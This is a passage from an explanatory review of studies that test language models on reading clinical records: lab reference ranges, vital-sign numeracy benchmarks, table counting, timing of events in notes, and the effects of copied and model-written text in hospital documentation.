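Requiring the model to always follow the printed range would prevent most of these errors, but the model would then repeat any mistakes in the laboratory's range. In *Inadequate pediatric reference ranges impede the diagnosis of X-linked hypophosphatemia and hypophosphatasia*, Steininger, Jablonska and colleagues (2025) sent Austrian laboratories identical blood samples from a healthy adult and asked them to interpret the results as if they came from a 4-year-old girl. The phosphate level was 1.08 mmol/L, below the lower limit for a child of that age, which is 1.33 to 1.57 mmol/L depending on the instrument. A level that low in a child can be a sign of an inherited bone disease.

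Of the 22 laboratories that replied, 12 called the phosphate normal, and only four gave a range close to the recommended ones for children. Their measurements were accurate, so the ranges were at fault. A model that had learned the children's range could have caught the mistake. The safest answer is to report the verdict from the printed range, note that the range looks wrong for a child, and recommend checking with the laboratory. A model that silently substituted its own range would be right here but wrong wherever the laboratory's range was correct and its own was not.

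Even a range with separate limits for each age group can contain errors. In *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel*, researchers checked the ranges that a laboratory network used in its reports. The upper limit for glucose was 6.38 mmol/L at ages 61 to 70 but 6.10 mmol/L for older people, so a result of 6.2 mmol/L would have been normal for a woman at 70 but high at 71.

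### Three newer models on real blood counts

Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, gave models complete laboratory reports, including the normal ranges. The reports were 100 blood counts from patients on their first visit to a Chinese hospital group for a blood disorder, such as leukaemia or a shortage of platelets. The models received each patient's age, sex, main complaint and examination findings, along with the blood analyser's warnings and the doctor's initial suspicion. The prompt was in Chinese and contained five tasks, a 500-word limit for the answer and a ban on disclaimers.

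Four laboratory physicians scored the answers for each task from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and safety, without knowing which model had written which answer. They also recorded two types of error, which varied by task: "hallucinations" (made-up facts) and "reasoning errors" (conclusions without enough clinical support). DeepSeek R1 scored highest on every quality except safety, where it did not differ significantly from GPT-5.

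| Task | Main errors |
|---|---|
| Explain the analyser's warnings | GPT-5 made 12 false statements, such as advice to correct a white cell count by hand when modern analysers do so automatically. |
| List the results outside their ranges | DeepSeek R1 misread the limits of a range once. |
| Explain how the abnormal results are related | All three models drew conclusions about the state of a disease from a single result. |
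| Suggest a diagnosis | The models stated that a disease had progressed without support from guidelines. |
| Recommend next steps | Grok 4 gave generic advice nine times and DeepSeek R1 once. |

The models misread only one range in 300 answers, which is much better than the Llama 2 results. This is still weak evidence that they used the printed ranges, because the team chose reports with characteristic abnormalities, and many of those results would be abnormal by any reasonable range. The sample also included no healthy people with one result slightly outside its range, so the study can't show whether the models' answers would have alarmed such people.

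Ye and colleagues then removed the doctor's initial suspicion from the prompt and changed nothing else. The share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis matched the final one fell from 93% to 79% for GPT-5, from 92% to 77% for DeepSeek R1 and from 89% to 72% for Grok 4. They interpret the drop as evidence that models need clinical context to read laboratory results.

A simpler explanation is that the doctor's suspicion often gave away the answer. With the full prompt, Grok 4 agreed with the suspicion in 96 cases and with the final diagnosis in 89. It must have agreed with both in at least 85, which suggests that the doctor was already right in at least that many. The lower scores are a better measure of what the models could work out themselves, though the models still had the patient's symptoms and examination findings, and nobody tested them on the blood count alone.

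### Normal for most people, unusual for this patient

A model can use the correct range and still miss an important change. Suppose a man's creatinine has been 0.8 mg/dL for years and rises to 1.2 within a week. Both results are within the Liberian range for men, but by the Cockcroft–Gault formula his kidneys now clear a third less creatinine. The 50% rise in a week also meets a standard definition of acute kidney injury.

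Personal ranges compare a patient's result with that patient's earlier ones. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the case for them using nearly 2 billion results from 30 common blood tests. For each test, it divided the typical variation within one person by the variation between people. A ratio below 0.6 means that people have distinct personal levels. The ratio was about 0.2 to 0.6 for the number and size of red blood cells, but 0.7 to 1.2 for potassium, glucose, sodium and calcium. Personal ranges are therefore more useful for red cell measurements than for glucose.

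A range based only on a patient's own history can make ordinary variation look abnormal, because a range drawn from few earlier results can be too narrow. It can also make an illness look normal if the patient was already ill when those results were recorded. Shah and colleagues therefore built NORMA, a model trained on sequences of laboratory results instead of text. Given a patient's age, sex and earlier results, NORMA predicts where the next result should fall if that result is normal by the population range. The researchers compared the three approaches in three groups of patients.

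| Patients | Abnormal by population range | Abnormal by NORMA | Abnormal by purely personal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli outpatients | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| American intensive care patients | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| South Korean surgical patients | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

The order of the columns partly reflects the method, because the team also counted every result outside the population range as abnormal under the other two approaches. It is more useful to compare results inside the population range. Among the Israeli outpatients, 27 of every 100 such results were abnormal by purely personal ranges and 12 by NORMA. NORMA's extra warnings were also more informative. Of every 100 patients who received one, 30 died during a follow-up of up to ten years, compared with 24 of every 100 for purely personal ranges.

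Across all patients, however, NORMA predicted death no better than the ordinary population range. Among the Israeli outpatients, it scored 0.752 and the population range scored 0.758, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its benefit is limited to patients whose results would otherwise pass as normal, and no trial has yet shown that the extra warnings improve their care. NORMA also does not account for medicines or known illnesses, either of which can explain a change in results.

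Chatbots do not calculate ranges of this kind by default, but a model with access to earlier results can report that a result within the normal range has changed sharply. It would need to check that the results came from comparable methods, because a change of method can look like a change in the patient, as in the D-dimer example. LLMonFHIR's model could not detect the rise in creatinine, because the filter would remove the earlier result of 0.8.

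## Seventeen models reading vital signs over time

To detect that a patient's creatinine has risen by half, a model has to find two results, put them in the right order and compare them. Hospital staff repeatedly record vital signs (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure), so these records are a convenient test of the same skills. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinicNumRobBench, a benchmark built from such records, and tests 17 models on it.

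### The same readings written three ways

The readings came from 200 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital dataset. Each patient had 1 to 50 sets of readings, and a program wrote each history in three formats. The first kept the data as labelled fields. The second put every set of readings into the same sentence template, with each vital sign's full name and units.

The third format imitated the style of real notes. The team searched 180,000 patient descriptions for passages that mention all five vital signs, kept 2,300 descriptions and replaced their numbers with the MIMIC patients' readings. The collection includes exam questions and published case reports, so the resulting notes are probably tidier than those a doctor types on a busy ward.

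The questions covered four tasks, which a few invented readings can illustrate. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.

| Time | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 118 | 84 |
| 10:00 | 94 | 96 |
| 12:00 | 88 | 104 |
| 14:00 | 101 | 92 |
| 16:00 | 82 | 110 |

| Task | Example | Answer | Questions in the benchmark |
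|---|---|---|---|
| Find | What was the heart rate at 10:00? | 96 | 240 |
| Calculate | What was heart rate divided by systolic pressure at 12:00? | 1.18 | 600 |
| Compare | When did systolic pressure first fall below 90? | 12:00 | 383 |
| Count | How many systolic readings were below 100? | 3 | 201 |

Nguyen and colleagues report a total of 1,624 questions, but their breakdown by task adds up to 1,424. The breakdown is otherwise consistent, so the total may contain a wrong digit.

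All the models had to work step by step in writing, without running code. An answer counted only if it matched the key exactly, apart from small differences such as "96.0" for "96".

### Finding is easy and counting is hard

The table shows six of the 17 models. Each cell gives the percentage correct with fields, then the percentage correct with note-style text.

| Model | Find | Calculate | Compare | Count |
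|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98.75 | 97.33 → 93.50 | 86.67 → 72.22 | 78.61 → 62.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 → 96.25 | 96.67 → 92.50 | 95.30 → 83.03 | 82.59 → 71.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.58 → 96.25 | 96.00 → 92.17 | 93.74 → 79.37 | 73.63 → 61.69 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 100 → 87.92 | 97.17 → 94.33 | 94.33 → 77.28 | 76.62 → 63.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 → 92.08 | 79.17 → 73.00 | 63.45 → 40.47 | 41.79 → 30.85 |
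| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.00 → 88.75 | 60.83 → 66.33 | 18.36 → 25.51 | 15.92 → 20.90 |

Finding a value is easy because the question includes the time of the reading, and the model only has to match it. Comparison and counting questions don't include a time that leads straight to the answer, so the model has to check one set of readings after another, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

The fixed sentences made little difference to the stronger models. GPT-5, for example, scored 79.60% on counting with sentences and 78.61% with fields. The note style did much more harm, and 16 of the 17 models counted less accurately with it. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy was already low.

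Some of that harm may come from the test itself. The team checked 100 of the note-style texts by hand and found that 96 were correct and the other four had a wrong, missing or misplaced value. GPT-5 answered 3 fewer of the 240 finding questions correctly, so faulty texts could explain that whole drop. It answered 33 fewer of the 201 counting questions correctly. Faults matter more there because a count depends on every set of readings. If 4% of single sets contain a fault, about a third of patients with ten sets have at least one. But most of those faults would involve a vital sign that the question doesn't ask about, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop in counting.

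It is also odd that GPT-5 did worse at comparing and counting than GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, so some of the lost points probably don't reflect poor number skills. For example, a patient's highest temperature can occur twice, and an answer key that accepts only one time would mark the other wrong. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

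### "The first time it fell below"

The comparing task had four kinds of question: when a vital sign was highest, when it was lowest, when it first rose above a limit, and when it first fell below one. Nearly all the models did worst on the last kind.

In the invented readings, the correct answer is 12:00, when the systolic pressure first fell below 90. A model that picks the lowest reading instead of the first one below 90 will answer 16:00. If it reverses the comparison and picks the first reading above 90, it will answer 08:00. If it treats 94 as below 90, it will answer 10:00. There are fewer ways to get the question about the lowest reading wrong, because the order of the readings doesn't matter and there is no limit to apply.

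Nguyen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the model has to follow the order of events and apply a limit in the right direction at the same time. This explains why "first fell below" is harder than "lowest", but not why it is harder than "first rose above", which also requires both.

A doctor who wants to know whether a drug caused a patient's low blood pressure needs the time of the first low reading. In the example, a drug given at 13:00 can't have caused the fall at 12:00, but it would look like a possible cause if the model gave the time of the fall as 16:00.

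### Abbreviations and missing units

To find out which features of the note style caused the extra errors, the team altered the fixed sentences and repeated the counting questions. They abbreviated the names of the vital signs, removed the units, did both, or changed the order and punctuation. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the extra errors, and the two together caused more than either alone. Changing the order and punctuation had little effect.

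This is better evidence about format than the note-style scores, because the altered sentences contained the same readings and were not longer than the originals. The note-style texts averaged about twice the length of the fields, so their length could have contributed to the errors.

This is probably because names and units both help a model attach each number to the right vital sign. In "Heart rate 98 beats per minute, oxygen saturation 97%", each number has a full name and a unit. In "HR 98, sat 97", each has only a short label, and either number would be plausible for either measurement. Swapping them is the same kind of error as reporting a patient's potassium as her glucose.

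Software that prepares records for a model can avoid part of this problem by keeping the full name and the unit, which are already in the structured data. Abbreviations in clinicians' notes are harder to fix, because a program that expands "MS" has to determine whether it stands for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

### Medical training lowered some scores

Six of the models had received extra training on medical material, which developers call fine-tuning. The benchmark also included the general models from which they came, so the effect of the training is visible. These are the scores with fields:

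| General model → medical version | Calculate | Compare | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma | 79.17 → 71.33 | 63.45 → 1.56 | 41.79 → 15.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini → MediPhi | 75.83 → 22.00 | 53.26 → 29.50 | 55.22 → 15.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Meditron3 | 89.17 → 83.33 | 67.36 → 36.29 | 60.20 → 50.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Meditron3 | 60.83 → 43.33 | 18.36 → 2.35 | 15.92 → 15.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → UltraMedical | 60.83 → 66.67 | 18.36 → 27.23 | 15.92 → 31.34 |
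| Llama 3.1 8B → Huatuo-o1 | 60.83 → 59.83 | 18.36 → 49.61 | 15.92 → 35.32 |

UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1 were better at comparing and counting than the model they came from. Their developers had trained them on step-by-step reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest preserved or improved their numerical skills. The other models may have learned to give short medical answers instead of working things out.

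Two of the largest drops are hard to interpret. Phi-3.5 mini ran in a reasoning mode and MediPhi did not, so medical training may not be the only cause of the difference between them. MedGemma's 1.56% on comparing is below the expected score from naming times at random for patients with ten sets of readings, so it probably failed to answer in the required form, for example by giving the reading instead of its time. All six medical models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show that medical training has the same effect on large ones.

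### Counting rows in hospital tables

In a second study, *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested counting on its own. They cut data on 50,000 emergency department visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York into tables of 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, with one visit per row. In the counting task, a model had to say how many rows met one condition. In the filtering task, it had to count the rows that met several conditions, at least one of which excluded rows.

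The team asked for the answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Count, direct | Count, step by step | Filter, direct | Filter, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 77.6 | 49.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4 | 70.4 | 46.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.0 | 72.3 | 35.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.1 | 42.4 | 21.9 | 35.8 |

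A model that must answer directly can't write down a running count. Working step by step lets it list the matching rows and then count them, but every row is another chance to make a mistake. Extra rows lowered accuracy far more than extra columns did. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o got about 95% right on the smallest tables and less than 60% on the largest.

A simple calculation shows that this fall is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Suppose the model judges each row correctly 99% of the time and needs every row to be right:

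```
5 rows:    0.99^5   ≈  0.95
25 rows:   0.99^25  ≈  0.78
```

GPT-4o matched the first figure but fell well short of the second, so it must have made more mistakes per row as the tables grew. It may have lost track of its position in the table or stopped applying part of the condition.

Some models did much better when they wrote code. The team asked each model for a short program to filter the table, then ran it. With this method, GPT-4o and the Qwen 2.5 models were almost always right. The program does the counting, so the model only has to state the conditions correctly once, however many rows there are.

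The study's evidence for code is more limited than its other evidence. Klang and colleagues tested code only on filtering, with 50 runs per model, and even 50 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Some models also failed to produce usable code. Llama 3.3 70B, which was the best at filtering step by step, put its code in the wrong format in 98% of runs. The models are all older (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024), and the study's tables described many patients, whereas a personal record describes one.

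Even so, the reason that code helps doesn't depend on the model's age. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact result: the code must be correct, and it must receive the relevant records. The invented patient from the start of this report has glucose results of 104 mg/dL and 6.9 mmol/L, both above the range. A program that counts values over 99 without converting units fails the first condition, because it finds only the 104. The second condition fails if a filter like the one in LLMonFHIR has kept only the latest result of each type. Even a correct program will then count at most one high potassium in a record that contains ten.

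Long records reduce accuracy less when the task is to find a single fact. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared accuracy on the shortest and longest quarters of a set of patient records, which ran from about 1,400 to 26,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%. A much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. A Finnish version of Llama, whose input limit was shorter than the longest records, fell the most, from 92.6% to 6.2%.

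### One note with three dates

Vital signs come with a time attached. Much of what matters in a record does not, and a model has to work out when it happened. The invented patient's doctor wrote on 11 September 2026 that her cough had gone "since she stopped lisinopril in June". That sentence and her latest blood test involve three dates:

| What happened | When | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
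| She stopped lisinopril | June 2026 | A phrase inside the note |
| The laboratory took her blood | 4 September 2026 | The date field of the result |
| The doctor wrote the note | 11 September 2026 | The heading of the note |

Suppose she asks whether lisinopril affected her potassium of 4.6 mmol/L. The drug can raise potassium, but it almost certainly didn't affect this result because she had stopped taking it more than two months before the test.

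A model can easily get this wrong if it orders the items by document date, which puts the blood test first and the end of lisinopril a week later. The patient then appears to have been taking the drug when she gave the sample. The prescription doesn't help, because it has the status "stopped" but no stopping date. The only evidence of when she stopped is the word "June", and the model has to take the year from the note's heading.

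It should also keep the date as vague as it is in the record. A timeline that changed "June" to 1 June would look more exact than the record and could put the event in the wrong order relative to another event that month.

### Questions that span several years

*TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIMER-Bench, which tests whether models can answer questions that depend on more than one date. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro real patient histories from an academic medical centre, covering three and a half years on average. The model wrote questions and answers and listed the dates of the evidence, and the researchers kept only questions that needed evidence from several dates. Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the questions and gave them 98 out of 100 for factual accuracy, but only 80 for the complexity of the reasoning about time.

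The team describes three ways in which models failed. The examples all come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Error | Question | What the model answered | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | How has the patient's weight changed over the past year? | It rose from 61.9 to 68 kg, between June and December 2021. | It fell from 68 kg in December 2021 to 64 kg in January 2023. |
| Wrong trend | Has the hearing loss in the right ear improved? | It has improved somewhat. | Nothing indicated an improvement. |
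| Wrong date | How tall was the patient at age 9? | 135.3 cm, measured in May 2011. | 139 cm, measured in September 2011. The patient was still 8 in May. |

The first answer is especially misleading because both weights are in the record. Someone checking them would have to look at the dates to see that the patient had since been losing weight.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 58% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 67%, according to a model judge whose scores agreed closely with clinicians'. Both are small, old models. Their wrong answers also include mistakes unrelated to time, so Llama's 42% error rate is not its rate of timing errors. Further training on 5,000 examples with dated evidence raised Llama's score to 65% and Qwen's to 69%, though Qwen's gain is within the margin of error.

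Cui and colleagues also found a gap in earlier tests. In MedAlign, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about long records, 55% of the questions concern the last quarter of the patient's history. Model-written questions concentrate on the beginning and the end. Either kind of test can miss a model that overlooks the middle years. Reasoning about time has received little attention. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) drew on twenty sources to design a scoring scheme for clinical answers in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, and only TIMER-Bench informed the part about time.

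### Putting symptoms in order

Newer models still struggle when a text contains few dates. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) uses reports to the American vaccine safety database from patients, clinicians or manufacturers describing what happened after a COVID-19 vaccination. A typical report has about 100 words and six symptoms. The model receives the list of symptoms and has to sort them into stages from earliest to latest, putting symptoms that began together in the same stage.

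CRAFT is also the name of the team's method for improving the answers. One model proposes an order, and a verifier scores it out of five and suggests corrections. If the score is below three, the first model tries again, up to four times in all. The table shows how often the whole order was right in the 3,166 reports where symptoms appeared one after another.

| Model | One attempt, no verifier | With CRAFT |
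|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.4% | 20.9% |

The verifier helped GPT-4.1 improve over several rounds. Llama and MedGemma made almost all their gains in the first round, mainly because the verifier corrected the format of their answers. Claude got slightly worse because the verifier often sent back good answers and the revisions introduced mistakes.

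The verifier's scoring explains some of this. Three of its five points depend largely on form, such as using every symptom exactly once, so an answer could reach the passing score of three even if its stages were wrong. In one example that He and colleagues describe in detail, an answer that matched the key perfectly also scored only three.

The models most often went wrong by merging separate stages. In the same example, the answer key lists insomnia first, then a muscle disorder, then shingles and finally memory loss. GPT-4.1 grouped shingles and memory loss at its first attempt and separated them after the verifier flagged the grouping. But the report, as quoted, gives a separate date only for the insomnia and lists the other three under February 2021. The only sign in the quoted passage that the memory loss came after the shingles is that the writer mentioned it later, so GPT-4.1's first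 answer may have been the more careful one.

Scores of 37% exaggerate how badly the models understand time, because one misplaced symptom makes the whole answer wrong and the answer key is debatable in places. GPT-4o mini drafted the key, and human annotators accepted 80% of its drafts unchanged. The models usually got the general order right but made mistakes in the details. On a measure that compares symptoms two at a time, where 1 is a perfect order and −1 is a complete reversal, GPT-4.1 with CRAFT scored 0.58 and Claude 0.55.

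### 608 timing errors in 52 hospital summaries

*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of timing errors. It used 52 complete discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when a patient leaves, from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston dataset. All the patients had at least one mental health diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each summary into single facts, which the researchers call events, and labeled the timing of each.

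| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The text of the event contains a date. | Surgery on 1 January 2000 |
| Approximate | The date follows from the admission, the discharge or another known date. | "5 days before admission", which means 1 January if the admission was on 6 January |
| Before admission | The event is earlier or long-standing, and no date can be worked out. | A history of depression |
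| Indeterminate | Nothing in the summary settles the timing. | Advice to have a scan "at some point" |

The model's instructions were never to guess, because a wrong date was considered worse than a vague one. For example, if a summary from 2010 contains "Quit smoking 7 years ago", the model should give the date as 2003, without a month or day.

The process produced 15,891 events, or about 300 per summary. Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked every event and confirmed 629 errors, of which 608 were about time. The errors affected fewer than 4% of the events, but 50 of the 52 summaries contained at least one. Only 21 errors were about anything other than time, so Gemini had copied the facts almost perfectly apart from their timing.

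In 175 of the timing errors, the model gave a date to something that should have been labelled "before admission". Of these, 151 were medicines the patient was already taking at home and 24 were personal details such as age. The medicine errors happened because a discharge summary usually lists home medicines under a heading such as "Medications on admission", and the model attached the admission date to each of them.

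The consequences could be serious for a patient who has taken lithium for years and arrives at hospital with a tremor, which lithium can cause. A timeline that dates the lithium to the day of admission puts the drug after the symptom, so a doctor who relied on the timeline would have reason to rule out the drug as the cause.

Many of the 608 errors are arguably a matter of convention, since a wrong label on someone's age does no harm and a patient already taking a medicine was still taking it on the day of admission. This argument is weaker for the medicine dates, because a reader of a timeline will naturally take the date beside a drug as the day the patient started it.

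### What the model judge missed

Zhang and colleagues also had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the same events. It found 602 timing errors and the human reviewers found 608, but these were often different errors. The model missed 169 of the 175 wrongly dated medicines and personal details. It also flagged 200 errors that the reviewers did not, most of them about whether a range of dates was right or precise enough.

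The usual measures of agreement can hide such a blind spot. About 96% of the events were correct, so a judge that approved everything would still agree with the reviewers about 96% of the time. The cause of this blind spot is less clear. The judge came from the same model family as the model it was checking and may have interpreted "Medications on admission" the same way. Its instructions also didn't explicitly mention home medicines.

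The blind spot also affects the researchers' comparison of 11 models, because the same judge scored them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.83 out of 5 for timing, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.81, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, scored 4.77. Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.44 and MedGemma 27B scored 2.67. The gap between the strong and weak models is too large to be an accident of judging, but the order of the top three means little. A summary could score 5 with up to 5% of its labels wrong, which is about 15 labels in a summary of average length.

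In the last step, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the corrected timelines into readable summaries. Here the judge made the opposite mistake and reported too many errors. Human reviewers upheld 39 of the 262 it reported. One summary accounted for 100 of the reports, and five of those 100 were real.

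## Copied and machine-written text in hospital notes

Much of the text in a hospital note is older than the note itself, so a model can put every note in the right order and still describe the patient as she was last week. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient progress notes, the regular updates that clinicians write on each patient. Clinicians had written only 18% of the text themselves. Another 46% was copied, and 36% came from templates, standard passages that software inserts and partly fills in with data such as vital signs.

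### Why doctors copy, and what goes wrong

A progress note has to be complete, but most of a patient's history, diagnoses and treatment plan doesn't change overnight. Editing yesterday's note is quicker than writing a new one, and it keeps details that a tired doctor might forget. Cahoon and colleagues add that billing rules and fear of lawsuits encourage long notes. Clinicians also copy from each other. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 45.9% of the duplicated text came from another author's note.

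Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 notes from one American intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The copied share was barely related to how many notes residents wrote that day (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match), so copying looks more like a habit than a response to a heavy workload.

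One reviewer checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against drug records, orders, scans and other evidence from the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

| Kind of error | Number | Copied text | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | A plan that doesn't mention ampicillin | An active order for ampicillin every four hours |
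| Wrong action | 143 | "holding quetiapine" | The patient was still receiving quetiapine. |
| Outdated statement | 58 | "stopping dobutamine" | Doctors had restarted dobutamine. |

The count of 58 outdated statements is probably too low. For example, the reviewer filed "No new imaging" under wrong actions, although a doctor had copied it from a note written two days earlier and the patient had since had two scans. The reviewer also didn't check the text that residents typed, so the study can't show whether copied text contains more errors than new text. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites an audit that found errors in 58% of notes with copied content, so the rate also varies with the hospital and the method.

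Recent laboratory results were a partial exception. In all of these notes, software had imported them through a template, so none was copied text. A model reading notes from this unit was therefore more likely to encounter an outdated plan than an outdated potassium result.

### True on day 1, false on day 4

The dobutamine case shows how copying can mislead a model. Dobutamine is a drug that makes a weak heart pump harder. Doctors can use ScvO2, the oxygen level in blood returning to the heart, to judge whether a patient needs it. ScvO2 falls when the heart pumps too little. A resident's note contained the copied sentence "ScVO2 improved today and stopping dobutamine", but since someone first wrote it, ScvO2 had fallen and the patient was back on the drug. The days in this table are invented.

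| Day | What happened | "ScVO2 improved today and stopping dobutamine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The oxygen level rises and doctors stop dobutamine. | New and true |
| 4 | The level falls and doctors restart dobutamine. | Copied and false |
| 6 | The patient is still receiving dobutamine. | Copied and false |

Suppose a doctor asks a model on day 6 whether the patient is receiving dobutamine. The newest note, from day 6, says the drug was stopped "today", which seems to mean day 6, two days after it was restarted. A model that relies on the most recent statement will answer no. If residents copied the sentence every day, it also appears in six notes, whereas the restart may be recorded in a single order.

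The model could avoid the mistake by finding the same sentence in the note from day 1 or by looking up the doses that nurses gave on days 4 to 6. A wrong answer would therefore be a model error, as in the lisinopril example.

### Removing the copies

Cahoon and colleagues built TRACE, a program that shortens notes before a model reads them. The hospital software made by Epic stores which templates and earlier notes an author drew on, but not which words came from them. TRACE works that out in four steps:

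1. It compares a note with one of its sources and finds the longest passage they share.
2. It repeats the search in the text before and after that passage until nothing matches.
3. It ignores matches shorter than 50 characters.
4. It deletes template passages and keeps only the first copy of each copied passage.

Epic's data are sometimes missing, so TRACE also looks for repeated sentences and paragraphs. A long enough passage counts as a template if it appears in more than five patients' notes, and as copied text if it appears more than once in the same patient's notes.

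In the dobutamine example, TRACE would ideally keep the sentence only in the day 1 note, where it was true and "today" meant the right day. The sentence has just 44 characters, so this would work only if the resident had copied it as part of a longer passage. Keeping only the first copy is also risky if a system later drops the oldest notes to save space, because it may drop the only remaining mention of something important, such as an allergy that doctors had copied from note to note for years.

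TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the notes of 1,000 randomly chosen Stanford patients, and about four-fifths of the removed text was copied. To test whether the removed text mattered, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the original and shortened notes. The average F1 score rose by 0.004 for 13 facts about liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for seven facts about pregnancy and birth. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Deleting random passages of the same total length gave worse results than TRACE, which suggests that TRACE mostly removed text that wasn't needed to extract these facts.

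TRACE removed only 24% of the text in the transplant group and 31% in the obstetric group, less than in the random sample, so these results don't show that half of any record can be removed without harm. The team checked by hand how well TRACE identifies templates, but not how well it identifies copied text.

The choice of facts is a bigger limitation. The transplant questions were about the patient's other illnesses, and most of the obstetric questions were about the birth. Statements about chronic illnesses or past events usually stay true however often doctors copy them, so the test had little chance of detecting harm from outdated statements or any benefit from removing them.

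### Notes written by a model

Models now both read and write hospital notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether model-written notes affect the next model that reads the record. For 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, they had seven models write the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. They used the doctor's own version as the standard.

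The team then added notes that made up as much as half of each record's final length. Depending on the version, these were passages copied from earlier notes, general template text, or summaries of the earlier notes written by the model Qwen3.8-27B. The additions had the same length and position in every version, so length alone could not explain a difference between versions.

Adding copied and template text left the summaries about as good as before, but adding model-written notes made them slightly worse. When model-written notes made up a quarter of the record, all seven models' summaries had less word overlap with the doctor's version than when the same share was copied text, by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points. When the notes made up half the record, the accuracy rating for the main reader, Gemma 4 26B, was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. Liu and colleagues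 call the effect modest, at about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary.

The team also had Qwen reword the copied notes without changing their content, and the reworded notes did no more harm than the copied ones. The harm from the model-written summaries therefore likely came from their content rather than their style.

Those summaries seem to have made minor details more prominent. When a quarter of the record was model-written, the main reader's summaries contained about four more statements on average than with copied text, and a smaller share of the statements matched the doctor's version. The share that contradicted it barely changed, so some of the measured harm may be true detail that a doctor would have left out, which is a milder fault than a false statement.

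The task also limits what the result shows about copied text. A summary of a hospital stay covers past events, so it should include the fact that doctors stopped dobutamine on day 1. Five more copies of that sentence in the notes might not harm the summary, but they could still cause a wrong answer to a question about today's treatment.

### Planted diagnoses

Doctors often mention an illness they consider unlikely, perhaps because the patient is worried about it. A model that writes the next note may describe the illness as one that doctors are actively considering. Liu and colleagues call this a diagnostic overcall and planted examples to see whether other models would repeat them.

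For each example, the team chose a diagnosis that seemed absent from the record. Qwen reworded a passage from a note, then added the diagnosis to it as an unconfirmed possibility. Six models summarised the record with and without the addition. A planted diagnosis counted as repeated only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the original. "Related" diagnoses often occur with the patient's main illness, and "unrelated" ones rarely do.

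| Model | Related diagnoses repeated | Unrelated diagnoses repeated | Accuracy rating on original records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

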